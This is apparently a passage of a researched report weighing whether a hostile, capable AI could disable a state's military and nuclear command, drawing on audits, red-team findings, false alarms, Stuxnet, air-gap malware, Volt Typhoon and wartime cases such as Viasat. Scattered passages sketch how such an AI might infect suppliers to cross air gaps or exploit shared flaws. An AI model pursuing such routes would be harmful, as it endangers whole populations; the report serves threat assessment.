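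Assessors also spent several years studying Air Force research at one complex, covering both the service's ordinary network and its Secret-level one, and reported weaknesses that exposed data. For the Army, they began planning tests of the parts of SIPRNet that units use in the field. They also found that ships reported and classified cyber incidents poorly, the services did not share cyber intelligence well, and commanders had trouble deploying and directing the teams that respond to break-ins. Slow sharing of warnings would considerably help the attacker in a coordinated attack on many headquarters.

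DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2018, as summarised by the government technology news site MeriTalk, drew on 50 tests with commands and services. Red teams were finding it harder to get in, but the office thought foreign adversaries were improving at least as quickly as the defences. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E carried out 49 assessments and recommended defences that assume an enemy has already broken in, which it considered justified by years of its own work. A year later, it reported that "relatively simple" cyberattacks delivered by radio, which an air gap does not stop, had critically disrupted missions.

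DOT&E also reported in 2018 that its red teams were less capable than the most advanced attackers, and in 2022 it blamed persistent shortages of staff and resources for its limited ability to imitate hostile states. Holding out against these teams therefore doesn't show that a command could withstand a major power, or an AI as capable as one.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office to drop functions that the law did not require, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 weapons efforts on a fast-track purchasing route. Its staff warned that the services could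 use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

Accounts differ on how many programmes the office stopped overseeing. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) says the number under oversight fell from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says the number started at 173 and 90 programmes were then removed. Both rely on GAO and probably describe the same cut, since 265 less 90 is close to 173. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or merger.

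It is less clear how much the Cyber Assessment Program itself lost. About seven months of fiscal 2025 came before the order, so the 72 activities counted may not indicate what the office can do now. The fiscal 2026 report will be the first to cover a full year with the smaller staff.

### Control systems at air bases

Computers called control systems run much of the equipment that military headquarters depend on for electricity, cooling, water and door locks. In 2016, Congress ordered the Pentagon to look for weaknesses in the control systems behind its most important infrastructure. The Joint Staff picked 64 installations, including 28 Air Force sites. National Security Agency specialists assessed 29 Air Force sites between 2019 and 2021, one more than the Joint Staff had picked.

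The Pentagon's Inspector General later checked what the Air Force had done about the results. The office now calls itself DoW OIG because the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second title since September 2025. For its *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026), auditors analysed the reports from 28 sites and visited five. They took a statistical sample of the flaws that the bases had reported as fixed or in progress, and a separate selection of flaws for which the bases had reported no action. They interviewed staff, read documents and inspected the equipment.

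The sample contained only flaws in the two most serious categories. If an attacker exploited a high-risk flaw, the likely result would be "strategic mission failure" or barely enough capability to carry out assigned missions. The auditors found that the Air Force had fixed some flaws, partly fixed others, made plans for a third group and done nothing about the rest. Censors removed the number in each group from the public version. It therefore shows that known flaws in these categories were still open at the end of 2025, at least four years after the assessments, but not how many.

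The public version gives more detail about the causes. All five bases lacked staff with the expertise to fix the flaws and relied on contractors. At one base, the auditors found flaws that a former security manager had recorded as fixed. In other cases, base utility engineers found that a flaw affected another organisation's equipment, assumed that the assessors had included it by mistake, and told nobody. Most of the owners began to hear about these flaws only after the auditors raised the matter.

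DoW OIG also summarises its February 2025 audit of the Navy, which had made "minimal progress" on similar flaws and did not know the status of some of them. The Air Force agreed to all the recommendations in the 2026 audit and promised to finish its corrections by the end of the year.

These findings weaken the case for treating military targets as independent. The five bases presumably differ in layout and equipment, but they had the same staff shortage, and two services had similar trouble tracking repairs. An attacker who learned how one base neglected its control systems would have a good idea of what to look for at the next. But the auditors did not choose the five bases at random, so their results may not apply to other sites.

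The consequences for nuclear forces are harder to judge. A base that lost cooling or electricity might lose computers and have trouble launching aircraft, although important facilities usually have backup generators. Submarines at sea would not be affected, nor would airborne command posts until they had to land. A 2023 review by the Air Force Audit Agency found poor access control and missing software updates in base control systems, but no sign that an adversary had got in. That is mildly reassuring, though the same poor security practices may also have let intruders go unnoticed.

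### Nuclear command systems and warheads

Published audits of NC3 itself have focused more on management than on hacking. GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) examined how the Air Force, which pays for about 70 percent of the Pentagon's NC3 systems, was overseeing them. The service had grouped 62 component systems as one "weapon system" so that a single organisation could manage them. Its officials understood the components' short-term needs but lacked the resources to plan for the long term.

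The auditors also reviewed eight programmes for new equipment, including radio receivers, terminals for aircrews and a voice-conference system for the President. All were making progress, but four had schedules so tight that any problem could delay them, and two planned to start development without an engineering review that GAO regards as good practice. These findings suggest that old components may stay in service longer than planned and that designers may have less time to find mistakes in the new ones, but they do not show whether an intruder could get in.

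A more direct examination, DoW OIG's *Audit of Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Cybersecurity* (2026), is under way. The Inspector General announced it in January 2026 to assess how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. No findings appear to be public as of October 2026. The Air Force base audit took about fifteen months from start to publication, and at that pace this one would finish in spring 2027. Much of it may stay secret. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined whether the United States could keep command of its nuclear forces after a nuclear attack, which is the purpose of the thin line, but its public page gives only the title, the date and a notice that no redacted version is available.

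Warheads seem to be a smaller problem for now. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains them, told GAO that current warheads generally contain little information technology at risk because they rely on older technology. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports from GAO's review that newer designs, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more. Each new weapon programme was still considering how to manage the risk. The agency based its assessment on its own preliminary reviews, which are weaker evidence than a test by outsiders.

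### From individual flaws to a failed order

Red-team results can overstate or understate how vulnerable an isolated network is. Teams often begin with a password, a network diagram or a place inside the boundary, which saves time but leaves out the step that isolation is supposed to make difficult. If an outsider has a one in a hundred chance of getting inside, a team that starts inside and always succeeds has tested only what happens after that rare entry. Testers also have only days or weeks, limited money, and rules against damaging equipment that the military needs. They generally cannot bribe a technician or tamper with a supplier's products. A capable AI might be more patient than any red team and run many copies of itself, but it would still have to get through the boundary that red teams often skip.

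A red team that takes full control of one system has also done much less than an attacker would need to do to neutralise a state. It usually stops once it has shown that the attack works, so nobody learns whether operators could have restored the system within an hour or worked without it. The Pentagon's exercise assessments are a better test because they examine the effect on a mission, but they normally involve one command at a time.

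Secrecy also distorts the public picture, because officials are probably more willing to publish findings about passwords and staffing than about flaws in a radio network. The public may be seeing only the less serious problems in NC3.

The most important figure missing from the public record is the probability that a properly authorised order would reach enough of the forces while someone was trying to stop it. No government has published an estimate. Calculating one would require the chance that the order gets through on each route and the chance that a single fault blocks several routes.

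If, for illustration, three independent routes each have a 70 percent chance of carrying the order, at least one works 97 percent of the time. A 5 percent chance of a shared flaw that blocks every route, for instance in the computer that prepares the messages, lowers that figure to about 92 percent. A fourth route would raise it only to 94 percent, and no number of further routes could raise it above 95. Repairing the shared flaw would help more than adding any number of routes, but an audit of the individual radios and satellites could miss the flaw.

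The government may not have had a good estimate either, at least in the past. GAO lists a classified report from February 2014 whose title includes the words "DOD Actions Needed to Better Assess Overall System Performance". Only the title is public, but it fits the Defense Science Board's complaint a year earlier that most nuclear systems had never been assessed end to end against the best attackers. The annual cyber assessments of NC3 that the law now requires may have filled this gap.

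An estimate made for war with another state might not carry over to a conflict with an AI. Planners can use physics to calculate how many transmitters a given number of warheads would destroy, but they have no comparable method for estimating the chance that an attacker has found a flaw nobody else knows about. An AI could also wait for a moment the planners had not assumed, such as when a backup aircraft was in maintenance or a satellite terminal was due for an update.

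## Failures and break-ins on isolated networks

Accidents are unplanned, so they show how nuclear crews and equipment behave without the limits of a test. Break-ins show how outsiders have got into networks that their owners considered isolated. As far as the public knows, nobody involved in these accidents or break-ins was trying to neutralise a state, and the best-documented accidents are more than forty years old.

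### False warnings of attack

In 1979 NORAD's headquarters, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected data from every missile-warning sensor and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and that centre's reserve in Maryland. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system, the other three posts also received data directly from the satellites and radars that detected submarine-launched missiles, so officers there could compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine attack with the sensor data.

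When something looked suspicious, the four posts held a conference call. Most calls were routine. In 1979 the posts held 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America and 1,544 for other reasons. A more serious call, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior officers and set off the first measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the President, but nobody had ever convened one.

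On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack that NORAD was using to test its computers appeared on the live warning display. William Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm*. According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed a problem within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

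Nuclear forces did not go on alert, but ten fighters and the President's flying headquarters took off, though the President was not on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an overview from a research institute that publishes declassified documents, also corrects the popular story that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Nobody established how the simulation reached the live display. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), then NORAD's commander, told the head of the Air Force that testers could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

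A later headline from the National Security Archive conflicts with Brown's timing. According to the headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles. Brown was reassuring the president about his own department, so his account may be too favourable.

The next false alarms came from a faulty circuit. NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May 1980 a circuit in the equipment that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Brown told Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds on 28 May. Nobody acted on the warning.

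At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the same display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. NORAD had no sign of a launch, but within about two minutes the duty controller at Strategic Air Command ordered bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

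Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from declassified documents. NORAD declared all clear after about three minutes and judged the information false after about fifteen, but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater thought the officer wanted to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation much too generous and thinks the staff were following their checklists.

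NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration over the next few days to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings came back. A program engineers had installed to catch the error failed. Bomber crews started their engines again, and Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, the kind of variety Lindsay recommends.

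NORAD's staff did not see the false numbers on their own screen because their data arrived by a different route, and they could not see what they were sending to everyone else. Afterwards they added a display of outgoing messages and changed the format of the line check. Strategic Air Command's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting crews under most conditions.

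The explanation still has gaps. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests, and Podvig notes that stray twos would not produce the six missiles on one display or the 9,000 on another. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blamed much of the system's shortcomings on poor management and attempts to adapt inadequate computers. In testimony four years later, GAO said that the chip cost 46 cents and that fixing equipment, procedures and management cost more than $16 million.

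Official views also differ on how dangerous the episodes were. Hart and Goldwater thought the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and nobody had taken an irrevocable step. GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". One false alarm seems to have nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then a second that raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's overview dates the calls to November 1979, while Podvig connects them with 3 June 1980.

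An attacker who wanted to keep a state from responding would gain little from false alarms like these, since each one made American forces readier to act. But Hart and Goldwater asked, without answering, whether the controllers could have handled a real attack if somebody had first fed erroneous data into the system and left them searching for the fault. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

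The false alarms of 1980 were also easier to recognise than a deliberate deception would be, because they came from a broken chip that produced nonsensical data. A capable attacker could show every command post the same plausible attack, but it would still have to falsify the satellite and radar data or explain why they showed no attack.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was commanding the Soviet bunker that received data from new early-warning satellites when the system reported one American launch and then others, up to five. Ground radars could not confirm or contradict the report until any missiles had risen above the horizon, so he had no second sensor to check it against. Petrov knew that the system had flaws, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He judged the alarm false in less than five minutes. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001),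 in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, think the satellite probably saw sunlight reflecting off high clouds above missile fields in Montana.

Petrov made a good decision, but he probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. Several levels of command separated him from any decision to launch, and Soviet planners generally expected to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before retaliating. His reasoning would not have helped him recognize a false alarm that showed a plausible number of missiles. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not cause false alarms from both angles at once.

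### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for about 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that these made up one-ninth of the land-based missile force. The squadron's five launch control centres can normally back each other up, but they depend on the same network of underground cables. The messages they send to check each missile's condition got out of sequence and jammed that network. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on a single walkie-talkie frequency.

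Early press accounts, repeated in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), blamed a power failure. General Frank Klotz, who led the Air Force command responsible for the missiles, said instead that equipment had malfunctioned in one launch centre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*. Contact returned after crews isolated that centre and shut it down. The Air Force had five control centres, any one of which would have been enough, but this was a common-cause failure because a fault in one centre blocked the cables that all five used.

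Terri Moon Cronk, writing for the Pentagon's news service, reported that backups were working and that a crew in the air could have controlled the launch if necessary. Such a crew reaches the silos by radio, so a jammed cable would not have stopped it. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, was less reassured. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he told a panel he had seen contact with a single missile fail perhaps three or four times in 300 alerts, and that losing contact with 50 pointed to "a very serious reliability issue".

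Officials found no sign of hacking, but the White House wanted to know whether a hacker could have caused a similar outage. According to Bruce Blair's 2017 newspaper article *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, the Air Force traced the outage to an improperly installed circuit card, and President Obama ordered investigators to look for similar vulnerabilities. Officials involved in the investigation told Blair that they had found some. He wrote that one was internet connections to the Minuteman silos, which could have let hackers interfere with the missiles' guidance systems.

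The assessment's findings, code-named Red Domino, remain classified, so outsiders cannot check Blair's account or learn how many silos had the problem. If he is right, the flaw matters for neutralising a state, because an attacker could have used it to disable missiles without a launch order or code. A flaw common to all the silos would also have removed the protection that comes from having hundreds of them. Submarines and bombers use different equipment, so an attacker would have needed another way to disable them.

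### The worm on the classified networks

In 2008 malicious software got onto the Pentagon's classified networks. In a 2010 Foreign Affairs article, *Defending a New Domain*, William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that somebody had inserted an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The software spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. Lynn said that a foreign intelligence agency had put it on the drive.

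Someone used a small drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, as staff regularly had to, and the worm went with it, without needing to defeat any encryption. According to the Pentagon news story *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, Lynn said defence officials had believed until then that nobody could get into the classified networks.

According to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, the clean-up, called Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months of stop-and-go work. The Pentagon banned removable drives for more than a year and then allowed them back under restrictions. The difficulty of the clean-up also helped persuade the Pentagon to create Cyber Command, which now runs its military operations in computer networks.

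According to the article's title, insiders doubted that a foreign spy agency was behind the worm. The dispute affects how much the episode shows about attackers' skill. If a spy agency planted the worm, the agency got past the isolation by waiting for someone to carry a drive across. If the worm was ordinary malicious software that arrived by accident, the classified networks were open to software that nobody had aimed at them, which is arguably worse.

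Getting the worm inside was only part of a successful operation. Lynn called it a beachhead from which data "could be transferred" to foreign servers, but he did not claim that anyone had stolen operational plans. Software on an isolated network cannot easily receive new instructions or send anything out, because both require crossing the boundary again. An intruder that wants to disable computers needs a return path less, since it can put the instructions in the software beforehand, but it then has to predict conditions on a network it cannot see.

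Nobody has reported that the worm stopped Central Command from running its operations. Removing it took fourteen months, but the military was using the networks for most of that time. If the worm had been built to erase data, staff would have had to restore computers while fighting two wars, and would probably have relied on telephones, radios and paper in the meantime.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known case of sabotage inside an isolated network. Computers with no internet connection controlled the plant's thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the useful form of the element. Journalists and former officials attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it.

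The attackers behind Stuxnet prepared for years. The security company Symantec found a version that was already circulating in 2007, and traces of the project from 2005. It estimated that the later version took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting many supporting staff. The journalist David Sanger reported that American laboratories tested the software on the type of centrifuge Iran used, including some that Libya had surrendered.

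The designers also had to know exactly which equipment the plant used, because Stuxnet did physical damage only where it found one particular arrangement of industrial controllers and motors. By September 2010 it had infected roughly 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Symantec traced the recorded infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, and researchers later identified several of them as industrial suppliers. A supplier's employee could carry the software into the plant without knowing it.

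Once inside, the software changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated from inspectors' reports that the attack destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges installed at the plant. Iran replaced them within months, and its production of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010.

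Estimates of the overall delay vary widely. Some American officials told Sanger that the operation had set the programme back by 18 months to two years. Lindsay, in a 2013 article on Stuxnet, judged the effect modest and temporary, and argued that the case showed how hard such attacks are. The disagreement is partly about how many centrifuges Iran would have installed without the attack, which nobody can observe.

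Stuxnet showed that an attacker can physically damage machines it has no network connection to, but attacking that one site took a lot of work. The operation depended on secrecy, because plant staff would keep running the machines if they thought they were just faulty, and its effects built up over months. An attacker trying to neutralise a military would need many different systems to fail at a chosen hour. However, it would not need to destroy anything, and making a computer unusable for a week is much easier than wrecking a centrifuge.

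A capable AI would presumably find the engineering easier, but it would still have to learn what is installed inside a closed building. Dutch and American journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had visited Natanz under cover, gathered information and helped get the software in. An AI would need its own source inside, or would have to steal the plans from suppliers who kept them on connected computers.

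### Malware built to cross an air gap

*Jumping the Air Gap*, a 2021 survey by the security company ESET, covers the 17 known sets of malicious tools that attackers had built over about fifteen years to reach isolated networks, including Stuxnet and the worm behind Buckshot Yankee. All 17 used USB drives to cross the boundary and targeted Windows computers. Most were built to steal documents.

Researchers have shown in laboratories that a computer can leak data through sound, heat or stray radio signals, but ESET found no public case in which attackers had used any of these to reach an isolated network. In practice, attackers have relied on people who carry files between computers on portable drives as part of their jobs. Defenders can restrict these drives, scan them on a separate machine or replace them with one-way links, but attackers still find drives to infect, even though organisations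 have known about the problem since at least 2008.

More recent attacks have also used removable drives. In October 2024 ESET reported that a group it calls GoldenJackal had used two different sets of tools against isolated computers, first at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and then at a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. The tools collected files of interest and held them until a drive could carry them to a connected computer. In early 2026 the American company Zscaler described a North Korean group's tools that use removable drives to carry commands to isolated machines and bring stolen data back.

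These newer tools solve part of the return-path problem, since an operator can send instructions in on one drive and receive results on another. But each exchange has to wait for somebody to plug in a drive, which may take hours or weeks. That delay is acceptable for spying, but it would seriously handicap an attacker that wanted to coordinate many isolated networks at once or adapt when defenders began to respond.

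The AI's advantage might be in attacking internet-connected computers outside the isolated networks. A human intelligence service has to choose which employees and suppliers to target, while a large population of AIs could perhaps infect computers at thousands of suppliers and wait for their staff to carry the malware onto bases. That would raise the chance of getting into some networks, but security companies might find one of the thousands of copies, as they eventually found Stuxnet.

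### The weapons agency and the networks around bases

Hackers have twice reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads. In 2020 Russian intelligence carried out a supply-chain attack by tampering with updates to SolarWinds network-management software, and thousands of organisations installed the malicious code by keeping their software up to date. The Department of Energy, to which the agency belongs, said that the code had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security functions.

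In July 2025 hackers reached the agency again by exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The department said they had affected a very small number of systems, partly because it had moved most of its work to Microsoft's cloud service. That October, the trade publication CSO reported that foreign hackers had also used SharePoint flaws to break into computer systems at the Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts for American warheads. Its sources disagreed about whether the hackers were Chinese or Russian.

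There is no public evidence that either intrusion reached a warhead design or a classified network. Business networks still contain staff lists, supplier contracts and delivery schedules that could help an attacker plan a way into better-protected systems. The agency has no part in sending launch orders, so even complete control of its networks would not prevent existing weapons from firing, though it might disrupt maintenance or corrupt work on new warheads over several years.

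China's activity in civilian networks near American bases is closer to preparation for sabotage than to ordinary spying. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it calls Volt Typhoon had entered critical infrastructure organisations elsewhere in the United States and in Guam, an island with major American air and naval bases. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. These targets did not fit ordinary spying, since a water utility holds little information worth stealing. The agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denies involvement.

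The victims included small organisations such as a public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the group had access for more than 300 days, according to the security company Dragos. In a separate campaign, Chinese hackers spent most of 2024 inside the network of one state's Army National Guard and collected data on its links with its counterparts in every other state, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo that became public in 2025.

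Nobody outside China knows how much of this access would work on the day of an attack. Utilities replace equipment, change passwords and sometimes notice intruders, and in January 2024 American officials announced that they had removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked office routers. The campaign nevertheless shows that an attacker can collect access to many organisations in advance, over years, as a simultaneous attack would require. These were ordinary connected networks, and the most important military systems are harder to enter and to stay in.

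### What the record leaves out

All of these cases became public because someone noticed a problem and someone else disclosed it, so the best-hidden intrusions are missing. Stuxnet had been doing damage for months before a company in Belarus found a copy, and several of the tools in ESET's survey became known only through leaks of CIA documents. Classified networks are probably even less visible to outsiders, since the security companies that publish most of the findings do not monitor them.

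Failed attempts are also missing, because there is usually nothing to publish when a guard confiscates a drive or a scanner blocks a file. Without them, the success rate can't be calculated from the known cases. If each of ESET's 17 sets of tools got into one network, the rate could be 85 percent (17 of 20 attempts) or less than 1 percent (17 of 2,000).

There is no public case of hackers stopping a nuclear force from receiving its orders, but this is similarly hard to interpret. It may mean that the task is very difficult. But a state that had found a way to do it would have good reason to save it for a war, because using it earlier would reveal the flaw and could easily start a war.

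## Cyber operations against armed forces in war

Several states have used hacking against an opponent's forces during a war or a raid. Because the defenders were trying to respond at the time, these operations come closer than any audit or accident to what a hostile AI would have to do. But attackers rarely describe their methods, officials on both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, and some of the most specific claims come from anonymous sources in news reports. The facts worth recording about each operation, where they have been published, are the target, the preparation time, the effect on the defending forces and its duration, and whether the attackers also needed physical force.

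### The Viasat attack

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers to the internet through KA-SAT, a satellite belonging to the American company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. According to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* (2023), the hackers got into a management centre in Turin on the evening before the invasion and a few hours later reached a server that delivered software to the modems. They did not touch the satellite itself. Nobody has said publicly how long they had prepared, but Viasat's security chief said that in some respects they had a deep understanding of how the network worked, which suggests they prepared for much longer than one evening.

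Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) puts the first malicious traffic at 03:02 UTC, just after 5 a.m. in Kyiv. Many modems across Europe began to drop off the network at about 04:15 UTC. Bateman (2022), in *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, places the attack an hour before Russian troops crossed the border. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023), writing for a European database of cyber incidents, date the first Russian missile strikes to 02:00 UTC, an hour before Viasat noticed anything. Both accounts could be right, since missiles can arrive before troops. If the missiles came before the cyberattack, Ukrainian commanders already knew that the war had started, so the hackers could hinder their response but not surprise them.

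The attack on Viasat took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline. Most were outside Ukraine, but the company says the attack hit most of the modems active inside the country. It says the government customers it served directly were unaffected. Ukraine's military and police still lost service because they were using some of the consumer modems.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, even though the hackers flooded it with traffic and then targeted particular terminals to keep them offline. Kerttunen and colleagues say Ukrainian authorities restored satellite and internet connections within two days. Some modems reportedly stayed offline for more than two weeks, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

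The first official account of the military damage came from Victor Zhora, a senior official at Ukraine's communications security agency, who told reporters in March 2022 that there had been "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Most people took him to mean military communications. Months later he told the journalist Kim Zetter that this was a misunderstanding (*Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, Zero Day). He said the army communicated mainly by landline and used satellite service only as a backup, so losing it did not interrupt coordination between the country's leaders and its forces.

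Some of Zetter's readers objected that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellite links once the Russians jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military replied that it owned too few Viasat terminals for losing them to have a huge effect, and that mobile phone service never went down.

Jamming clearly hurt Ukrainian forces. Colonel Leonid Khoda, who commanded a Ukrainian tank brigade, told the Washington Post that military communications "were completely paralyzed" at times, and commanders had to travel to their troops' positions to give orders. Bateman thinks it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the loss of Viasat added to the problems caused by jamming, and that the two together gave Russian forces an edge in many early engagements. Even at its worst, the command system still partly worked, because officers could drive to their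 soldiers.

Experts who agree on most of these facts still disagree about how much the attack mattered. Bateman quotes one who called it perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history and another who saw no military advantage in it. CNA's *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023) attributes part of the wider disagreement to method, since some analysts look for evidence of Russian activity while others ask whether it had any strategic impact. Neutralising a state requires strategic impact, and Ukraine kept fighting after the attack.

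The Viasat attack was the best-known part of a much larger effort. Bateman cites Microsoft's count of 22 Ukrainian organisations that faced destructive attacks in the first week of the war, mostly by software that erases data. Attacks fell to an average of about three a week over the next five weeks, and to one a week by mid-April. Bateman found no publicly known case in which Russian hackers directly disrupted Ukrainian military equipment in the field, although The Economist reported that they had penetrated and disrupted unspecified military "networks" or "kit".

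When hackers attacked Ukrtelecom, Ukraine's largest landline provider, in March 2022, the company cut off most of its private and business customers to keep the service running for the military. National connectivity on its network fell by 85 percent and largely recovered by the next day. The Ukrainian government said military operations were unaffected. Ukrtelecom could prioritize the military because it still controlled its network. An attacker with full control of the provider could cut off the military instead.

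Russian forces also lost satellite communications four years later, without any hacking. Ukraine had replaced much of its lost satellite capacity with Starlink, whose terminals began to arrive four days after the Viasat attack, and Russian troops later bought terminals from grey-market dealers. In February 2026 Ukrainian officials got thousands of these deactivated. Kitachayev (2026), in the Moscow Times, describes infantry who no longer knew what was happening on their flanks and drones that could not transmit in real time. In the last two weeks of that month Ukraine took more territory than it lost, for the first time since 2023. US European Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russian capabilities had been "temporarily yet significantly degraded", according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

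The Starlink cutoff probably harmed an army in the field more than the Viasat attack did. The Russians had come to rely on a single provider they did not control, and a provider that cooperates with the other side can switch off terminals without breaking into anything. An AI that gained control of such a company could do the same to any army that depended on it. But the Russian army kept fighting, and the damage was temporary, according to the American assessment.

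### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 US forces flew into Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had begun "layering different effects" to create a pathway for the approaching helicopters. President Trump credited "a certain expertise that we have" with putting out most of the city's lights. Cyber Command told reporters it was "proud to support" the operation, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), but did not say what it had done.

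The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) cites more specific claims from unnamed officials, who say that Cyber Command cut power to the capital and disrupted air-defence radar and handheld radios. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects ‘at the Forefront’*, officials at a Senate hearing later that month declined to discuss particular capabilities, but one said that the Joint Staff had spent the previous six months building a new cell to plan such effects.

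The claim about the power supply is the easiest to check, and it looks doubtful that hacking alone caused the outages. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos and photographs of bullet holes, fire and wrecked equipment at three or more substations. Grid and military experts who reviewed them concluded that this damage was enough to explain the outages. A Venezuelan systems engineer told the publication that there was no widespread blackout and that the affected areas lost power for a couple of hours, which fits physical damage better than hacking. Hackers may still have cut the power briefly before the shooting started. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, guessed that the planners needed months to find cyber targets and days to choose targets for weapons.

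Venezuela's command reacted too late. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* (2026) says that electronic warfare "and possibly cyber" had heavily degraded it, and that the country's air defences stood undisguised in the open. US aircraft also attacked those defences with weapons, according to Caine's remarks in Fox News' *Inside the lightning US strike that overwhelmed Venezuela’s defenses and seized Maduro*. About 150 aircraft took part, including Growlers, which jam radars. Mark Cancian of CSIS told Fox News that "we don't really know what cyber did".

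RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* (2026) adds that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years and depended on one dam for 70 to 80 percent of its electricity, and that it was unclear how well the country's air defences worked. It argues that the mission depended on disabling those defences, and that jamming or bombs could have done this with or without a blackout.

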